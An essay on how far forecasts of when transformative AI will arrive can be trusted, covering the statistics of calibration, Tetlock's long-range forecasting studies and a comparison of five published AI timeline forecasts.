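Some critics think that no forecaster can justify a number like "50% by 2031". In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with the frequency of similar past events, a theory that both of them trust, or a record of good judgement. They were writing about the risk of human extinction from AI, and they find that the probabilities people give for it have none of this support.

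"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that no past event is similar enough to give a frequency. Astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts by counting thousands of small ones and extrapolating, but nobody can model technology and government in this way. Forecasters therefore have to rely on judgement, and their estimates vary widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the top quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, at least a hundred times the estimates from the bottom quarter of superforecasters.

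Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record wouldn't settle whether to trust someone's forecasts about AI. If someone who predicts elections well announced that aliens will land within a year, we shouldn't believe it, because the two subjects have so little in common. A record is also a very poor test of tiny probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. With the logarithmic score, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell reliably which of them is better.

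### How much of this applies to arrival dates?

Arrival dates are easier to forecast responsibly than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because people can check them and learn which forecasters to trust. Barring extinction, people will be able to check in 2032 whether transformative AI arrived when forecast. The disputed probabilities are also mostly between a few percent and 50%, and telling those apart takes dozens of forecasts instead of millions.

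Other parts of the argument still apply. The reference classes for AGI give very different base rates, and Narayanan and Kapoor use estimates based on the brain's computing power as an example of a theory with tenuous assumptions. A good record of forecasting benchmark results might also be weak evidence that someone can forecast when the economy will change.

The usual reply is that people have to make decisions anyway, and every decision implies something about the probability. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $10 billion if transformative AI arrives by 2031 and nothing if it doesn't. The preparations are worth paying for if the probability is above 10%. A government that refuses to estimate the probability still has to choose, and if it keeps the money, it acts as though the probability were below 10%. One reader of the essay commented that the uncertainty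 applies to both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is also a forecast about something that has never happened.

Their partial answer is that they object only to governments restricting people's freedom because of numbers that nobody can explain to the public, not to companies or individuals using such forecasts. This is a reasonable standard for laws, but it doesn't help anyone decide what the probability is. The usual reply shows only that we need some probability, not that we should trust the published ones.

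A middle position is to give a range of probabilities, such as 10% to 50%, which is enough to settle many decisions. Across that whole range, preparations that are worthwhile above 2% are justified and those that need 60% aren't. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But if the threshold is 30%, the range doesn't settle the decision, and any rule for breaking the tie amounts to choosing a number. A range is also harder to score, because nobody can prove a very wide one wrong. It is probably best to publish both a number and a range, since 30% alone could come from someone confident in that figure or someone undecided between 10% and 50%.

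### How little one outcome settles

Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2031 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives, the evidence favours the first forecaster by

0.5/0.1 = 5 to 1

and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only

0.9/0.5 = 1.8 to 1

Someone who starts out thinking the two forecasters are equally likely to be right would become 83% confident in the one who gave the higher probability if transformative AI arrives within five years, but only 64% confident in the other if it doesn't.

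Checking every year doesn't add any evidence. If both forecasters assume a constant yearly chance of transformative AI, the first's is 12.9% and the second's is 2.1%. Each year without it then favours the second by 1.12 to 1, and five such years multiply to the same 1.8 to 1. At the end of 2028 the ratio would still be less than 1.3 to 1.

Only a series of forecasts can show whether someone is calibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives many different events a 50% chance, but only 35% of such events really happen. We want a test that wrongly accuses a calibrated forecaster no more than 5% of the time and catches this one 80% of the time. These two requirements correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard deviations, so the number of independent questions is

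n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65)) / (0.5 − 0.35)]² ≈ 85

If a calibrated forecaster gives each of 85 events a 50% chance, between 34 and 51 of them should happen about 95% of the time. If the true frequency is 35%, about 30 will happen on average, and the total will fall below 34 about four times in five. Larger errors take far fewer questions to detect. It takes about 194 questions to distinguish a true frequency of 40% from the forecast 50%, but only about 10 if the true frequency is 10%.

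AI questions are far from independent, because one surprising year moves most of the answers together. If the outcomes have an average correlation of ρ with one another, n questions are worth only

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. However many questions a forecaster answers, they can't be worth more than 1/ρ.

| Average correlation | What 85 questions are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
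|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | No limit |
| 0.01 | 46 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 16 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 |

If the correlation is above 0.012, which seems very likely for questions about AI, no survey taken on a single day can distinguish 50% from 35%, even with thousands of questions.

Asking the questions one after another brings the forecasts much closer to being independent tests. A calibrated forecaster who sees each result before making the next forecast shouldn't make errors that follow a pattern, because anyone who noticed the pattern would correct for it. But at one question a month, it takes seven years to reach 85 questions, and each has to resolve within the month. A forecaster can build a record quickly only on short-range questions, which may take a different skill from long-range ones.

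### Does short-range skill carry over?

The evidence for superforecasters' skill comes mostly from short-range questions. In the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified them, most forecasts covered events one to six months away. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed older long-range forecasts in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* (2019) and found them hard to learn from. In 1964, for instance, some forecasters predicted that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Nobody can say whether they were right, because it is unclear whether a machine that only does well on IQ tests would count. Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were and had little incentive to be accurate. They gave no simple method to compare their forecasts against, so it is hard to tell whether the correct ones were difficult or easy.

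Muehlhauser did find one encouraging result from the Good Judgment Project. About a year before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often as chance, while superforecasters did much better and were about as accurate as they were four months before closing. Superforecasters' skill may therefore fade slowly as the forecast horizon lengthens, but this is weak evidence about forecasts five or ten years ahead.

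The best long-range data come from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Philip Tetlock, whose research introduced the idea of superforecasters, had asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 about events in the next 5, 10 and 25 years. They estimated the chances that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and those in 1997 also estimated the chances that borders would change. By 2022, Tetlock and colleagues could score all of these forecasts:

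| | Experts on the subject | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: average Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Nuclear weapons: share of forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 23% | 45% |
| Borders: average Brier score | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Borders: share of forecasts above 50% that were wrong | 24% | 27% |

Nuclear experts forecast clearly better than other well-educated people, even 25 years ahead. They also did better than always predicting no change and, over the whole set of questions, better than always giving the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. A follow-up article, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), reports that they stayed ahead whatever probability a decision-maker chose as the threshold for acting. Experts on border disputes had no such advantage, and errors grew with the length of the forecast two and a half times as fast on border questions as on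 nuclear ones.

There is some evidence that long-range forecasting can work, but it is thin. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, so the experts' success depends on three countries. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and their scale made them give unlikely events either 0% or 10%. The nuclear experts gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, while the others gave it 13%. The experts scored better because there was no war, but we can't tell from one outcome whether 5% was too low and the world was lucky.

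Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear experts did well because building a bomb depends on engineering principles they understand, but no comparable principles explain when a region will secede. AI forecasts involve both kinds of problem. Scaling laws and chip production are more like building a bomb, while regulation and investors' patience are more like secession. Tetlock and colleagues also chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance.

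On AI questions, Prieto found no strong evidence that Metaculus forecasts made about two years ahead were less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. But the forecasts barely beat chance overall, so there was little room for accuracy to decline over longer horizons.

Another difficulty is that people with opposite views about AGI can make the same short-range forecasts. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree mainly about what high benchmark scores mean, rather than how fast the scores will rise. If both forecast the scores perfectly, their identical records won't help us tell which of them is right about AGI.

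### What a forecaster can show

Nobody can produce 85 independent arrivals of transformative AI, so a forecaster has to earn trust in other ways.

Someone has to be able to decide whether the event has happened. If a precise definition is too difficult, the forecaster can name judges in advance. Muehlhauser mentions a Metaculus question about a supposed new source of nuclear energy, where two named people would decide the outcome and a panel of three physicists would settle any disagreement. The definition also has to be demanding enough to be useful. Metaculus once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with it, because the question only required AI to do well on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They thought policymakers could learn very little from a forecast with such a weak definition.

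The forecaster should publish a full distribution, including the chance that the event never happens, because a single date can hide an implausible belief about later years. Suppose someone gives 50% by the end of 2031 and 55% by the end of 2036. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2031, the forecast implies only a 5/50 = 10% chance that it arrives in the next five years. The yearly chance falls from 13% before the end of 2031 to 2% after it. The forecaster should justify that drop, which could be sensible if they think the rapid growth of computing power will either produce transformative AI soon or run out.

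People often misjudge how much an event's probability grows over longer periods. An event with a 10% chance of happening in every five-year period has a 19% chance of happening within ten years and a 41% chance within 25. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave a probability of at least 10% for the shortest period raised it too little for the longer ones. The nuclear experts came closest to the correct figures.

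A conditional forecast should come with the probability of its condition, so that people can still score part of it if the condition fails. Policymakers also need separate probabilities with and without the laws they are considering. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that the chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth might be close to zero because we would deflect it, which would be a terrible reason to stop preparing to deflect asteroids. Similarly, a forecast for 2031 that already allows for new laws can't help legislators decide whether to pass them.

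A dated record of revisions lets others look for mistakes before anyone knows the outcome. A consistent forecaster can't expect to raise a probability next month, since anyone who expects to end up at 60% should already be at 60%. Kokotajlo seems to have broken this rule slightly in December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, he had private information that pointed to earlier dates and expected his next revision to move his median earlier, but he didn't change it.

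The size of the revisions is informative too. If a forecaster starts at probability p and updates correctly, the squares of all the changes, including the last jump to 0 or 1, add up on average to

p(1 − p)

If a forecast starts at 50%, the squared changes in its probability should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the question resolves. A forecaster whose total is usually larger overreacts to news, and one whose total is usually smaller reacts too slowly. Corrections to the *AI 2027* model cut its probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%, which added 0.0625, or about a quarter of the expected total. It would take a long record of revisions to show whether such large changes are too common.

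It also helps to say in advance what would change the forecast, because an inconvenient result is then harder to explain away. Kokotajlo did this well in the same December post, where he wrote that he would move to earlier dates if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and to later ones if it grew twofold or less.

A model of transformative AI also implies probabilities for earlier milestones, and the forecaster should publish and score them. METR's finding about Anthropic was a test of this kind for the AI Futures Model. The most useful milestones are those on which rival forecasters disagree. Suppose the forecaster who gives 50% for 2031 also gives some milestone an 80% chance by the end of 2028, while the forecaster who gives 10% for 2031 gives it 30%. If the milestone arrives by then, the evidence favours the first forecaster by 2.7 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second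 by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 to 1, which is much stronger evidence than five years without transformative AI. But if they give the milestone 80% and 75%, the outcome will provide little evidence for either forecaster over the other.

Modellers can also test a model on earlier data, for example by fitting it using only information available at the end of 2023 and comparing its forecasts with what happened in 2024 to 2026. This is a weaker test than a real forecast, because the modeller already knows the answer and may choose a model that fits it. It also can't test how much AI will speed up AI research.

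Some assumptions are easier to test. The AI Futures Project uses the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. METR's trend began in 2019, so the rule would extend it to about 2033. Someone could test the rule by collecting old trends in computing, energy and transport that had lasted seven years and counting how many lasted another seven.

Readers also need to know how much the date moves when each input changes, and which inputs are guesses. Forecasters should vary inputs together as well as one at a time, because two modest changes in the same direction can matter more than one large one. It also helps to have people with different views choose inputs for the same model, as Kokotajlo and Lifland do.

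The forecast should stay about the same when the question is reworded. A forecaster can check this by giving the date by which they think transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving and, a few weeks later, estimating the probability that it arrives by that date. If the second answer is 30%, the first wasn't a settled belief, and the published range should be wide enough to include both.

Finally, the forecaster has to beat a simple baseline. Anyone who has said every year since 1956 that AGI won't arrive in the next twelve months has been right every time, and this perfect record is worthless as evidence of skill. Good calibration can be almost as empty, since someone who always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Tetlock and colleagues split the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for this ability, which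 they call *refinement*. Lower is better for both:

| Nuclear forecasts | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.034 |
| Others | 0.003 | 0.054 | 0.057 |

The two groups were almost equally well calibrated. The experts did better almost entirely because they could tell which countries were likely to build a bomb. For AI, extending the current trend is a good baseline. Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat it.

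### How five forecasts compare

| Requirement | Biological anchors | AI Futures Model | AI Impacts survey | LEAP | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event that someone can judge | Partly: the date when training becomes affordable | Partly: depends on what a company would rather give up | Partly: "every task", with no judge | Yes: a vote of the panel | Yes: four tests |
| Full distribution | Yes | Yes | Partly: a curve through three answers | Partly: a few dates, plus the chance by 2100 | Yes |
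| Stated conditions | Partly: warns that regulation could cause delays | Yes, since August 2026: no deliberate slowdown | Partly: feasibility, not adoption | Yes: arrival by 2100, with its own probability | None stated |
| Dated revisions | Yes: 2020 and 2022 | Yes, with reasons | Partly: different people each time | Partly: the same people, on AI's impact | Yes, but the forecasters change |
| Scored milestones | Partly: algorithms improved much faster | Partly: under 4% for the speed-up at Anthropic | Partly: 28 years too late on a famous maths problem | Yes: too low on time horizons | Partly: a weak record on other AI questions |
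| Tests on earlier data | Not shown | Hardly possible for AI's effect on research | No model | No model | No model |
| Sensitivity to inputs | Partly: single values for some growth rates | Yes, for the main inputs | Partly: a reanalysis using medians | Not shown | Not shown |
| Same answer in other words | Not shown | Partly: three anchors agree, but share assumptions | No: 2047 or 2116 | Not shown | Not shown |
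| Beats a simple baseline | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Barely, on other AI questions |

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. The AI Impacts survey's two wordings produced dates 69 years apart, which is enough by itself to rule out treating 2047 as a calibrated median. The missing sensitivity tests matter less for LEAP and Metaculus, because their dates come from people's judgement rather than a model whose inputs can be varied.

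The most important gap for the AI Futures Model is that it hasn't been fairly compared with a simpler method. The AI Futures Project has published unusually detailed forecasts and graded its own scenario, but this doesn't show that the model predicts better than a straight line through recent data. The project could test this by publishing the model's probabilities for a dozen measurable quantities every quarter, next to those from a plain extrapolation, and scoring both.

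LEAP could put the same questions to its panel, so that experts, superforecasters, the model and the extrapolation would all have records on the same events. One new question a month for two years would give 24 results. If the results were close to independent, they would be enough to distinguish a true rate of 50% from one of about 23%, but not from one of 35%.
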